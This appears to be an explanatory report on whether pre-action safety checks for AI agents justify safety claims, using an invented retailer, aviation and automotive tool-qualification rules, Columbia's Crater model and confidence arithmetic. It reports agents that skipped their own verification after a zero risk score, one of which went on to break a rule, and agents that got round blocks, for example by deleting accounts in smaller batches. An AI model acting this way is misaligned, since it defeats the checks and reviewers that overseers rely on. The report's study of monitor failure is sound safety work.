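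Zhao and colleagues conclude that verifying individual actions does not make a whole session safe. That probably explains part of the scores, but they would look the same if some violations came from actions that were not eligible for checking, or from harms that the available rules did not cover. An engineer who cited the sandbox result would know that at least one of his supporting claims can fail, but not which one.

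Other research gives clearer examples of harm that builds up over several steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 629 recorded agent sessions, 523 of them risky, for studying failures that arise under ordinary conditions and stay hidden over many steps before causing serious harm.

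A check can take earlier steps into account. DreamGuard, built by Lin and colleagues, keeps a compact running summary of the session and scores both the immediate danger of an action and the accumulated risk. It can hold an action because of the accumulated risk even if the action looks harmless by itself. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long sessions. When Lin and colleagues tested it while the agents were working, however, its safety rate was 72.9%. A check of this kind would support the retailer's claim about combined steps much better than a simulator that treats each action separately, but the retailer would still have some failures to account for.

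### When the agent is reassured by a pass

Agents can also treat a pass as certification. Zhao and colleagues describe three sessions in which an agent consulted the optional check, received a risk score of zero, and used the score to confirm what it had already planned. One was the session, described earlier, in which the compliance report broke an access rule. In another, an agent about to publish a document wrote that the zero score "supports proceeding with the publish" and repeated the action unchanged, with no further verification. That session had no recorded violation, and the agent had verified the document's claims beforehand.

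In the remaining session, an agent was appealing a platform's decision about a video. The check's reply included a general instruction to come up with a safer next action. The agent noted the instruction, called the advice "essentially clean", and concluded that all the conditions for the appeal were satisfied, which the score had not established. The benchmark recorded a violation in this session, although it may have come from a different action.

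Three selected sessions cannot show how often this happens, or whether the agents would have behaved differently without the score. Agents with no check also broke rules in the sessions Zhao and colleagues describe. But the sessions raise a defeater that the engineer might otherwise overlook. If his agent can see the check's results, it may verify less for itself after a pass, and evidence of how carefully it worked before the check existed may no longer apply.

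### Rewording the case

An engineer who cannot support one of the claims can look for better evidence, change the system, or claim less. Claiming less is usually the quickest option, and it shows readers where the gaps are.

Suppose the retailer's engineer has closed the loophole for the clean-up script and can prove that the harness deleted exactly the accounts the check had tested. He has no answer to the other four defeaters. His original claim was:

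> The customer-records agent causes no irreversible data loss in the retailer's live systems.

What his evidence supports is closer to this:

> In September, the harness executed a deletion in the order or billing database only if the simulator predicted no loss of the listed record types within 60 seconds.

Each change addresses a doubt he could not remove. He names two databases because the simulator lacks the warranty system, and he refers to listed record types because the check has no rule for the rest. He sets a time limit because the simulation runs only that far ahead. He writes "a deletion" because the check tests actions one at a time, and "predicted" because he does not know the miss rate. He includes the month because a new version of the agent or the database could change the results.

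The new wording is almost the same as the measured claim he started with. It may disappoint a manager who hoped for a statement about safety, but she can see from it that nobody has tested warranties and decide whether to extend the simulator or keep the agent away from accounts with warranties.

The top claim also has to change. If the engineer narrows the claims underneath but leaves "no irreversible data loss" at the top, the argument has the same gap at a higher level. He should expect people to shorten his wording when they copy it into a form or a slide, so the limits need to be in the claim itself, not in a footnote.

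Changing the system may support a stronger claim than any improvement to the simulator. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, observe that when engineers cannot show that a component has the required properties, they can sometimes place it in an architecture where it "needs little or no trust". They consider this especially relevant to machine learning, because such systems may lack the designed structure that would give engineers reason to believe they have those properties.

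The retailer could let the agent mark accounts as deleted but not erase them. A separate program, outside the agent's control, would erase the marked accounts after 90 days. The engineer could then claim, without relying on the September passes, that the agent cannot permanently delete a customer record within 90 days. The evidence would be the database's permission settings and a successful test of restoring records.

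This claim has defeaters too. An agent that cannot delete a record may still be able to overwrite the address in it, so the database would have to keep earlier versions. Someone also has to notice a wrong deletion before the 90 days are up. But an engineer can check both points by inspecting the database and the firm's procedures, without having to establish how well a model predicts harm.

### A smaller claim for one layer of defence

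Developers of pre-action checks could reasonably reply that this standard is too high. If a check is one of several defences, alongside restricted permissions, backups and a human reviewer, they do not need to prove that it makes an agent safe. The retailer might claim only that the check reduces the number of harmful deletions, while admitting that the simulator omits the warranty system and looks only 60 seconds ahead.

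The evidence for this smaller claim is fairly good. Enforced checks improved safety adherence for every agent that Zhao and colleagues tested on office tasks. Assurance 2.0 also allows for the claim, because Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a cheaper case with less evidence may be adequate for a less critical system or claim. They cite the aviation software standard DO-178C, under which requirements can be less detailed at lower levels of criticality.

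A month of passes is the wrong kind of evidence even for the smaller claim. A useless check that passed everything would have produced 100,000 passes in September, more than the real one did. The 570 blocks are much more informative, because a person could read them all in a few days and establish which of the blocked actions would have done harm. In the invented example, 170 would have. The engineer can then support a useful claim, that the check stopped 170 harmful actions in September, without knowing anything about the 99,430 actions that passed.

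He would also have to look at what the agent did after each block, because it may have found another way to the same result. *The Verifier Tax* reports that in experiments with agents on airline and retail tasks, enforcement intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions but rarely led to the agent completing its task safely. If the retailer's agent responded to a blocked bulk deletion by deleting the same accounts in small batches, the block did not protect those accounts.

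The reply also depends on the other layers working as the case describes. The retailer's case might list the simulator and the reviewer as separate layers, each catching some of what the other misses. But the reviewer sees the simulator's result before she decides. If a pass leads her to approve without looking, she won't catch the actions the simulator wrongly passes, and the retailer has one layer fewer against those errors than its case lists.

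## When other industries let a tool's result replace a person's check

Aviation engineers were tempted to let tools replace human checks long before AI agents existed. They use software tools to look for errors in the programs that run on an aircraft. When a tool finds none, their rules let them skip a check that a person would otherwise do, if they can show that the tool is reliable enough for that particular use.

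### When an aviation tool needs qualification

In 2011 the standards body RTCA published DO-178C, guidance on developing aircraft software, and DO-330, a companion on the tools developers use. EASA, the European aviation regulator, says in its guidance *AMC 20-115D* (2017) that following both documents is one acceptable way to satisfy it, but not the only one.

Tool qualification means formally showing that a tool is reliable enough for people to use its output without a separate check. According to *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), developers must qualify a tool if nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that certification requires. The tool must then provide at least as much confidence as the process it replaces.

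Many tools don't need to be qualified because someone verifies their output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) gives the example of the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Developers test the compiled software anyway, so they don't usually have to qualify the compiler. A tool that looks for errors is harder to exempt, because someone must also independently confirm the activity it replaces. To meet this condition, the retailer's reviewer would have to establish for herself that the deletion does no harm, which she could not do by reading the log entry.

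If a tool does need qualification, DO-178C sets the level by three criteria:

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so that they could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that can only miss an error, but whose results developers also use to justify dropping or reducing other work.
- Criterion 3 covers tools that can only miss an error and that replace nothing beyond the check they perform.

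The level also depends on how much harm the aircraft's software could do if it failed. TQL-1 is the most demanding qualification level and TQL-5 the least.

| Effect of a software failure | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (level A) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous (level B) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major (level C) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor (level D) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

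The number of objectives falls from 76 at TQL-1 to 14 at TQL-5. At TQL-5, developers write down what they need the tool to do and test that it does it, without examining how its makers built it. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that they must also check that these requirements are complete and relevant to their planned use. Otherwise a tool could pass every test against a wrong requirement, much as CrowdStrike's validator compared files with a faulty definition. TQL-4 adds a description of everything the tool does, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool matches the description.

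Criterion 2 requires extra work because aviation relies on several checks in a row, which Pothon compares to filters. An automated checker might confirm that source code follows the company's coding standard. If the developers also drop a separate review because the checker found nothing, they remove a filter and need better evidence that the checker can make up for the missing review. Developers who cannot reach TQL-4 may still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but then its result counts only towards the check it performs.

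### The retailer's check under the aviation rule

The retailer's check can miss a harmful deletion but cannot cause one, as long as it only passes or blocks what the agent proposes. A check that rewrites the agent's command could do damage itself, so it would be closer to criterion 1. Caper would also be closer to criterion 1, because it keeps the changes from its trial run.

Suppose the firm's procedure allows a bulk deletion only if nobody still needs the order and billing records, none of the accounts has a live warranty, and the firm does not have to keep any of the records for tax. The simulator covers only the order and billing records.

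If a reviewer examines all three points herself before she sees the simulator's result, the simulator replaces none of her checks, and the firm could use it without qualifying it. If she relies on the simulator to check the order and billing records but still looks up warranties and tax herself, the simulator replaces only the check it performs. Criterion 3 covers this case, and the firm would test the simulator on deletions whose effects on those two databases it already knows.

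If she approves the deletion because it passed, without examining anything herself, the pass also replaces the warranty and tax checks, which the simulator never carried out. This use falls under criterion 2, so the firm needs stronger evidence for the simulator than in the other two cases, even though the simulator is the same in all three.

DO-178C's levels do not apply to a retailer, and lost customer records would probably rank low on a scale that starts with aircraft crashes. At the lower levels, criteria 2 and 3 both lead to TQL-5, so the choice between them would not change the qualification level, but the requirements would still have to be relevant to the tool's use. The reviewer who relies on the pass is using it as evidence about warranties, and a simulator with no copy of the warranty system would fail any fair test of whether it can provide that evidence.

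### How carmakers rate a tool

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in cars, gets to a similar result by rating a tool in two ways, which Siemens, a seller of electronics design software, summarises in a blog post. Tool impact is whether the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. It is TI1 if there is an argument that the tool can do neither, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is the level of confidence that the tool's mistakes will be prevented or caught. TD1 is high, TD2 is medium, and TD3 covers everything else.

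The two ratings combine into a tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always at TCL1, which requires no qualification. A TI2 tool is at TCL1 if it is rated TD1, TCL2 if rated TD2 and TCL3 if rated TD3. TCL2 and TCL3 both require qualification. Aviation numbers its levels in the opposite direction, with level 1 the most demanding.

"Confidence level" is a slightly misleading name, because TCL1 does not mean the tool is accurate. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains that a tool can also reach TCL1 because the user's existing processes are highly likely to detect its errors. A simulator that missed 60% of harmful deletions could therefore be at TCL1 if people reliably caught the ones it missed.

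The retailer's check is TI2 because it could fail to detect a harmful deletion. If the reviewer relies on the pass, almost nothing would catch the check's mistakes before the deletion runs, so the rating is TD3 and the check needs qualification at TCL3. If the reviewer inspects independently, TD2 seems more realistic than TD1, the rating that would let the firm skip qualification, so the check would still need it. Even Yan's participants blocked only about 60% of the actions that went too far, which is hard to call the high confidence that TD1 requires.

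Both industries' exemptions give a firm a reason to overstate how well its people review. An approval on every change request looks like independent verification, and it costs much less than qualifying a tool. The prescribing experiment suggests that a reviewer who sees the check's result first is not independent of the check. Reviewers could perform much better when they have no check result to look at, so the retailer should base the detection rating on how often they catch harmful deletions that have passed the check.

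### What Crater predicted about Columbia

Tool qualification assumes that people can write down what a tool has to do and test whether it does it. This is harder with simulations, because people often need them most in situations that nobody has tested. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is the best-known example.

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit its left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-protection tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that the foam was about 400 times the volume of the debris used to calibrate and validate Crater. The engineers' own upper estimate of that ratio was 640.

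Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the tile's thickness, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated the damage in its calibration tests and because its formula did not account for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

Those considerations were sensible, but Crater's overestimates came from tests with small projectiles. They gave little reason to expect an error of the same kind, or even in the same direction, for a projectile hundreds of times larger. The engineers were right not to take Crater's figure at face value, but they lacked good evidence for a more reassuring one.

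The foam had hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of carbon panels instead of tiles, so even a perfect prediction of tile damage could not have established that the crew was safe. The engineers had a similar formula for the panels, calibrated on ice impacts.

The engineers concluded that there was no threat to flight safety, but they had considerable doubts about the analysis. A manager passed on their conclusion orally to the team running the mission. According to the Board, that team focused on the answer and paid little attention to the uncertainty behind it. Engineers had also asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, so that they could rely less on the formulas, but managers did not obtain any. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven people on board died.

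Crater produced a warning that people explained away, whereas the retailer's simulator produces no warning. Zhao and colleagues' household agent is closer to the Crater case, because its check identified the live power strip and then rated the hazard as manageable. In both of these cases, the result had become reassuring by the time the decision reached someone with the authority to act.

### What a simulation result has to come with

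NASA developed its *Standard for Models and Simulations* partly in light of the Board's findings and first issued it in 2008. The current version (2024) requires a record of the model's intended use, including the decisions its results will inform, and of its "domain of validation". This domain is the range of inputs for which the model's results compare well with data from the real system or a suitable substitute.

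Anyone who uses the model outside that range must attach a warning to the results. The warning must give the type of limit, how far the user exceeded it, and how that affects the results. A report to decision makers must also include the uncertainty, as a number or a description, or state clearly that neither is available. Under these rules, the mission's managers would have received the conclusion from Crater together with a warning that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests.

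Suppose the retailer's engineers have compared the simulator's predictions with real deletions of up to 2,000 accounts. Under NASA's rules, the log entry for the 41,000 accounts would read more like this:

> The simulator predicted no loss of order or billing records within 60 seconds. The deletion is about 20 times larger than any used to validate the simulator, and the effect on accuracy is unknown. The simulation did not include warranty records, and no estimate of uncertainty is available.

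A reviewer could still approve the deletion after reading this, but she would know what to look up first.

NASA also asks how much a decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. Its example scale for the model's influence runs from 1, where people decide mainly from observations of the real system, to 5, where they have only the model. The simulator's influence is 5 if the reviewer relies on its pass alone, and lower if she opens a sample of the live accounts first. The consequences of a wrong deletion don't change, but the simulator has to be more credible when nothing else supports the decision.

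ASME V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices, bases the amount of validation on how much the model influences a decision and the consequences of getting that decision wrong. Under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, carmakers are expected to show that their simulation tools are credible before they use virtual tests as evidence.

These rules cannot stop people from relying on a poor model. NASA's standard, for instance, grades validation from 0 to 4 but sets no minimum grade. It only requires projects to choose their own thresholds and report how the model did against them. When a deadline is close, some managers will read that a simulation went far outside its tested range and accept the result anyway. But they will have to make that choice knowingly, which Columbia's managers largely did not.

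### Checks that change with every update

A qualified tool keeps its status only while the tool and its environment stay the same. Under DO-330, as Zietsman (2026) describes it in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, if only the environment has changed, the developers must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool has changed, they must analyse the impact and requalify whatever the change affects. Even a small change can require requalification if it alters what the tool's output shows about the software.

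The retailer would run into both situations often. Updating the language model inside the check changes the tool, and updating the agent changes the environment, because the new agent may propose kinds of deletions that the check has never had to judge. In either case, the retailer would have to show that its old test results still apply.

This rule is already difficult to meet with conventional tools. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that verifies software mathematically, describes an acute tension between rapid development and DO-330, because each release that changes the program's capabilities may need requalification. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) raises the same problem for language models that write safety-critical code.

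Learned checks make the impact analysis much harder. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a changed line to the functions that depend on it and retest those. Retraining a language model can alter any part of its behaviour, and nobody can tell by inspecting the new model which judgements have changed. The retailer would have to run every test again, because any judgement might have changed.

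That is at least feasible at TQL-5, where developers only test the tool from outside. Suppose the firm keeps a set of 200 past deletions that it knows were harmful. The old version of the check missed 30 of them and the new one misses 24, which lowers the miss rate from 15% to 12%. But the new version might have fixed 16 of the old misses and added 10 new ones, all involving tax records. A reviewer who had learned that the check was good at tax records would then be worse off, despite the lower overall miss rate. The firm therefore has to compare the two versions case by case.

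TQL-4 carries over much less well, because nobody can completely describe what a large language model does, and a retailer that rents one from a vendor may know little about its architecture. Aviation requires TQL-4 for its most critical software when a tool's result replaces checks that the tool does not perform. The rules are therefore hardest to apply where relying on a pass would save reviewers the most work.

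In the handbook for its standard, NASA (2026) extends the same approach to AI models that predict how a real system will respond. That would include a world model forecasting the effects of a deletion, but the approach fits less well where a classifier only judges the text of a command. NASA wants people to test these predictive models on data independent of the training data. It acknowledges that they often cannot inspect the model or its training data, which may make evaluation "difficult or impossible". The retailer's own past deletions would make good test data if the vendor had not trained the model on them.

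The handbook also expects people to evaluate, justify and authorise each change to a released model before releasing the revision. The retailer could do this only if its vendor let it keep using the old version while it tested the new one. Testing also delays any improvement. If the new version really does miss 24 harmful actions in 200 instead of 30, and the agent proposes 200 harmful actions a month, each month of testing lets through six more. A firm might reasonably adopt an update quickly when a person still reviews each deletion, but insist on full testing when a pass from the check replaces that review.

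Another option is to separate the part of a tool that changes from the part people rely on. In a 2017 report to NASA, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues studied this for a model checker, a complicated program that searches a design for violations of its requirements. They looked at how to make it produce a proof that a separate program could check, and whether developers could qualify the proof-checking program instead of the model checker.

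The retailer could do something similar with warranties. The learned check would output the claim that none of the 41,000 accounts has a live warranty, and a short database query would test that claim against the warranty system. An engineer can read the whole query, and it doesn't change when the vendor updates the model. But this works only for harms that someone has thought of and can express as a query. For other harms, the firm still depends on the learned check or the reviewer.

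## Judging confidence when a check and a reviewer are counted together

A firm that cannot qualify its check may still hope that the check and the reviewer together are good enough. Suppose the retailer's engineer writes in his assurance case that the check misses 15% of harmful deletions and a careful reviewer misses 40%, so only 6% (0.15 × 0.40) get past both. This multiplication is correct only if the reviewer is as likely to catch the harmful deletions the check missed as the ones it caught. Someone has to judge how much to trust that assumption, and not all of engineers' methods for judging assurance cases handle it well.

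### How practitioners decide whether to believe a case

Most practitioners seem to judge confidence without calculating it. Researchers interviewed 19 people with experience of assurance cases and found that the most common methods were review by colleagues, defeaters and checklists. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that 13 of the 19 had negative views of quantitative methods, 5 had no clear opinion and 1 had a positive one. Some doubted that anyone could reliably turn qualitative information into a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates.

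A good outside reviewer can find problems that the writers of the case did not look for. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system which found that the system might launch inadvertently. Someone involved in the review attributed this partly to the reviewers' mindset, as they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. A reviewer of the retailer's case would probably ask how the engineer knows that people catch the deletions his check misses, and he would have to admit that he had only multiplied two averages.

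Some engineers write a separate confidence argument. In the safety argument, they might state that a reviewer approved each deletion. In the confidence argument, they would then give the reasons to trust her approval, such as what she could see and how often she had caught planted errors. This keeps the main argument short, but engineers can end up completing the confidence argument as a formality.

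Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, discuss a technique that scores a hazard log, the list of dangers engineers have identified. One of its questions is whether someone other than the log's author verified it. They imagine two hopelessly incompetent engineers who work separately and keep good records of doing so. The technique could give their log very high confidence. A form that recorded only whether the retailer's check and reviewer were separate would give the retailer the same undeserved credit.

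### Confidence as a number

Confidence expressed in words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. They also describe how numbers did harm before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, although engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

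Bayesian networks can represent safeguards that fail together. An engineer graphs the factors the conclusion depends on, draws arrows to show which affect which, and gives each factor probabilities that depend on the factors pointing to it. Software then calculates how evidence about one factor should change belief about the others.

In an example that Bloomfield and Rushby adapt from earlier work, the graph starts with a specification, the written description of what a program should do. Engineers use the specification both to write the program and to decide which test results count as correct. A mistake in the specification can therefore cause a fault in the program and make the tests accept it. With probabilities that Bloomfield and Rushby say they plucked from the air, an incorrect program passed its tests 33% of the time. This fell to 13% when they required high confidence in the specification's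 testability before testing began. Because the probabilities were invented, only the pattern matters. The retailer would have the same problem if it gave its agent and its check the same list of records to keep and that list left out tax records. The agent would propose deleting them and the check would pass the deletion.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets people leave some of their belief uncommitted. The retailer's engineer might put 60% on a deletion sparing every live warranty and 10% on it cancelling some, and leave the other 30% open because the simulator has no warranty data. His belief that the deletion spares every live warranty is 60%, and the plausibility of that claim, one minus his belief in the opposite, is 90%. This describes his ignorance better than a single figure would. However, the theory's original rule for combining evidence assumes that the sources are independent, and it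 is not known whether the check's pass and the reviewer's approval are. Researchers have proposed many other rules but haven't settled on one.

Graydon and Holloway collected 12 proposed methods of this kind. Five were based on Bayesian networks, six on Dempster-Shafer theory or related ideas, and one on weighted averages. They reproduced the published examples for ten, then varied the examples and got implausible results from nine.

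Six techniques for judging confidence let good evidence hide bad or missing evidence. Graydon and Holloway tested one on a system with 21 hazards, where the evidence that engineers had dealt with the hazards was mostly sound. They changed the evidence for one hazard from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable, and the score for the whole safety claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When they then described 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08. A retailer using this technique could hide its untested warranty system behind 20 well-tested record types, or expose it by grouping those record types together.

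The techniques also had little evidence for them. Most proposers gave a worked example with a plausible answer. One pair ran an experiment with 31 Master's students, but used the students' answers both to set the method's parameters and to assess its accuracy.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method, part of Assurance 2.0, avoids the masking problem because they calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound. Someone would have rejected the claim about the badly supported hazard before an average could hide its low score. That is a fair answer to the counterexample, but it depends on getting the earlier judgement right, which is the hard part. If nobody at the retailer notices that the simulator lacks warranty data, the case will be judged sound and the calculation will start from the wrong figures.

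Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate confidence in the top claim by multiplying the confidence in each supporting claim, or by adding up the doubts. Both methods give very low confidence in the top claim of a large case, almost regardless of its content, and they no longer recommend either for general use.

Barrett and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied the earlier methods to a safety case for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Part of the case claimed that a developer would take its system offline within seven days of a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack. The developer would have to detect the attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and shut the system down within another day. Multiplying illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in these steps gives 22% confidence in the claim, while adding the doubts gives a lower limit of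 zero. For a fragment of a safety case with seven components, Barrett and colleagues found that each needed 99.3% confidence to reach 95% overall, which they expected to be very hard to achieve for judgements about the future.

They also tried to make the input figures less subjective by asking a panel of 50 simulated experts, all instances of the language model GPT-4o-mini. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus. Its estimates of how likely various defeaters were to hold were similar across ten runs.

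Similar answers are not enough to show that a confidence judgment is right. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable. Fifty instances of one model probably share many blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who reached their views separately.

### What a month without blocks is worth

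Confirmation measures, such as Good's weight of evidence, are a more modest use of numbers because they rate only one piece of evidence at a time. Bloomfield and Rushby describe another popular one, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, in which E is the evidence and C the claim:

support = [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

The result is 1 if the evidence could appear only when the claim is true, 0 if it is equally likely either way, and negative if it counts against the claim.

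Suppose the retailer has a second agent, which updates delivery addresses, and the check blocked none of the actions it proposed in October. That is the evidence, E. The claim, C, is that the agent proposed no harmful actions that month. Assume that if C is false, the agent proposed ten harmful actions, and that the check never blocks a harmless action, so P(E | C) is 1.

If the check has an independent 15% chance of missing each of ten harmful actions, the chance that it misses all ten is 0.15^10, or about 6 in a billion. The support is then almost exactly 1, and a month without blocks looks like near proof that the agent behaved well.

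Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the check is blind to this whole class of harm. It might, for example, have no rule against sending one customer's parcels to another. If it is blind, it misses all ten actions. If it isn't, it misses each with the same 15% chance as before. So

P(E | not C) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.15¹⁰ ≈ 0.3

support ≈ (1 − 0.3) / (1 + 0.3) ≈ 0.54

An agent that proposed a thousand harmful actions would give the same result, because a blind check would miss those too.

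The engineer can use the same figures to calculate a probability, which the measure itself does not give. If he initially gave C a 50% chance of being true, a month without blocks would raise that to about 77%. It should also raise his estimate of the chance that the check is blind from 30% to about 46%, because a blind check never blocks anything, while a working one would almost certainly have blocked something if the agent had misbehaved.

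The engineer can't tell which calculation applies from the check's average miss rate. A check with a 15% chance of being unable to detect this class of harm, and no other faults, also misses 15% of these harmful actions on average. For that check, the support is about 0.74. The engineer has to find out whether misses occur independently or together, such as by sorting the misses in a test set by type of harm.

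Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise applying such measures informally, with ratings like low, medium and high. That seems right here, since nobody could justify choosing 30% over 25% or 40%. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows that the possibility of blindness is the assumption that matters most.

### Why two safeguards miss the same actions

Engineers have long combined safeguards that fail in different ways. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, link the practice to the saying "two heads are better than one". For example, a system can run two differently written versions of a program, so that it fails only if both do.

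In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) compare this with an argument that has two legs, or separate lines of support for the same claim. One might expect two legs to give more confidence than either alone. They studied this gain with a Bayesian network, which let them model how testing and mathematical verification depend on each other.

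In the retailer's case, the pass and the reviewer's approval are two legs of the argument that a deletion is harmless. Even if the reviewer never sees the check's result, the two are unlikely to be independent, because some deletions are harder to judge than others. Suppose 80% of harmful deletions are plainly harmful from the command, while the harm in the other 20% depends on records elsewhere.

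| Harmful deletions | Share of total | Check misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm plain from the command | 80% | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Harm hidden in other records | 20% | 55% | 80% | 44% |
| All | 100% | 15% | 40% | 10% |

The averages are the engineer's own 15% and 40%. Within each row, the check and the reviewer miss deletions independently, so the last column is a simple product. Yet together they miss 10% of all harmful deletions instead of the 6% he calculated. In general,

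share both miss = (check's average miss rate × reviewer's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together from one deletion to the next. Here it adds four percentage points to the chance that both miss. In the earlier example, the reviewer would stop 10 rather than 18 of the 30 harmful actions that passed the check.

Covariance can also be negative. A warranty specialist might skim commands but always look up the customers' other records. If she missed 45% of the plain harms and 20% of the hidden ones, she would still miss 40% overall, but only 4% of harmful deletions would get past both her and the check. A firm can therefore do better than independence, but only if the reviewer is good at catching the harms the check tends to miss.

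### The overlap in the planted-command study

The planted-command study gives an empirical estimate of the overlap. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. Together with the totals, these figures are enough to calculate how many commands both stopped and how many both let through.

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it | Total |
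|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier passed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 5% (6 of 116) of those the classifier missed. If the testers' catches had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and both would have missed about 100 commands instead of 110. Chance alone would produce a shortfall this large in fewer than one in a hundred studies.

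That estimate of chance treats the 1,053 commands as separate cases, but Anthropic does not report how many of them were different. If the testers received commands from a short list, the 116 misses could come from only a few commands, and the overlap would reflect the quirks of those few. The overlap differs from chance in the direction one would expect if some commands were hard for everyone, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

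The overlap added only ten misses among 1,053 commands because the testers caught so little in the first place. The loss could be much greater for a better reviewer. If Yan's participants did worse by the same proportion on what the check had missed, they would stop about 7 of the 30 harmful actions that passed, instead of 18. The proportion could well differ for more attentive people, so this is only a guide to how much the assumption of independence could matter.

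The testers never saw the classifier's verdict, so none of this overlap came from relying on it. A reviewer who sees "no harm predicted" has a further reason to miss what the check missed. If seeing a pass cut detection by a little more than half, as the missing alert did in the prescribing experiment, the 7 would fall to about 3.

Together, the two effects can make an approval very weak evidence. Barrett and colleagues explain that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first alone, but unsurprising if the claim were also true. An approval after a pass is rarely surprising. In the earlier example of bulk deletions, a pass left a 1 in 61 chance of harm. If the reviewer catches 5% of the harmful deletions that passed and never rejects a harmless one, her approval lowers the chance of harm only to about 1 in 64. If she caught 60% of them, it would fall to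 about 1 in 150.

### A combined figure the engineer can defend

The engineer could report a range that includes his 6%. If he knows only that the check misses 15% and the reviewer misses 40%, the share that gets past both could be anywhere from zero, if the reviewer catches everything the check misses, to 15%, if she catches none of it.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the same reasoning for confidence in claims. Their formula for independent legs multiplies the doubts, so 95% confidence from testing and 90% from automated analysis of the code combine to 99.5%. If the legs overlap completely, the second adds nothing and confidence stays at 95%. When the dependence is unknown, they suggest trying both calculations to see how much it matters.

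They also multiply the result by confidence in the assumption that the legs are independent enough. With 90% confidence in that assumption, the 99.5% falls to about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This seems too harsh, because testing would still justify some confidence even if the legs overlapped.

Another of their formulas, the chain of confidence, avoids this by estimating the risk if an assumption holds and the risk if it fails, then weighting each by the probability of that case. If the retailer's engineer thought independence and complete overlap were equally likely, he would expect about 10.5% of harmful deletions to get past both safeguards, halfway between 6% and 15%.

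The upper limit of 15% holds as long as the reviewer cannot override a block. But the check and the reviewer together may do worse than the reviewer alone. Suppose a reviewer would catch 60% of harmful deletions without a check. If a poor check caught only 30%, and the reviewer then caught only 26% of those that had passed, together they would catch about 48%.

All these figures use the reviewer's average miss rate, which is the wrong one to multiply. The correct formula is

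share both miss = check's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate on actions the check passed

It does not assume independence, as long as the second rate comes from reviewers who see the pass. The retailer already has most of what it needs to measure that rate. In the test set described earlier, the old version of the check missed 30 of 200 harmful deletions. The retailer could recreate those 30 requests in a copy of its systems, mix them with many harmless ones, and give them all to reviewers with the pass displayed.

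If the reviewers caught 8 of the 30, the pair would miss about 11% of harmful deletions. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 8% to 13%, even if the 15% were exact. Reviewers who suspected a test would probably also catch more than they do in routine work.

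## Counting the harmful actions that passed

The calculations so far have taken the check's miss rate as known. In the worked example it is 15%, because 30 of the 200 harmful actions passed. But the engineer can't identify those 30 from the retailer's September log, which has 570 blocks and 99,430 passes. He needs evidence from outside the log to estimate how many of the passes did harm.

### Why misses go uncounted

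Blocked actions are easier to notice than passed ones, which simply run. When the classifier in auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the user and lists the action under a "Recently blocked" tab, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

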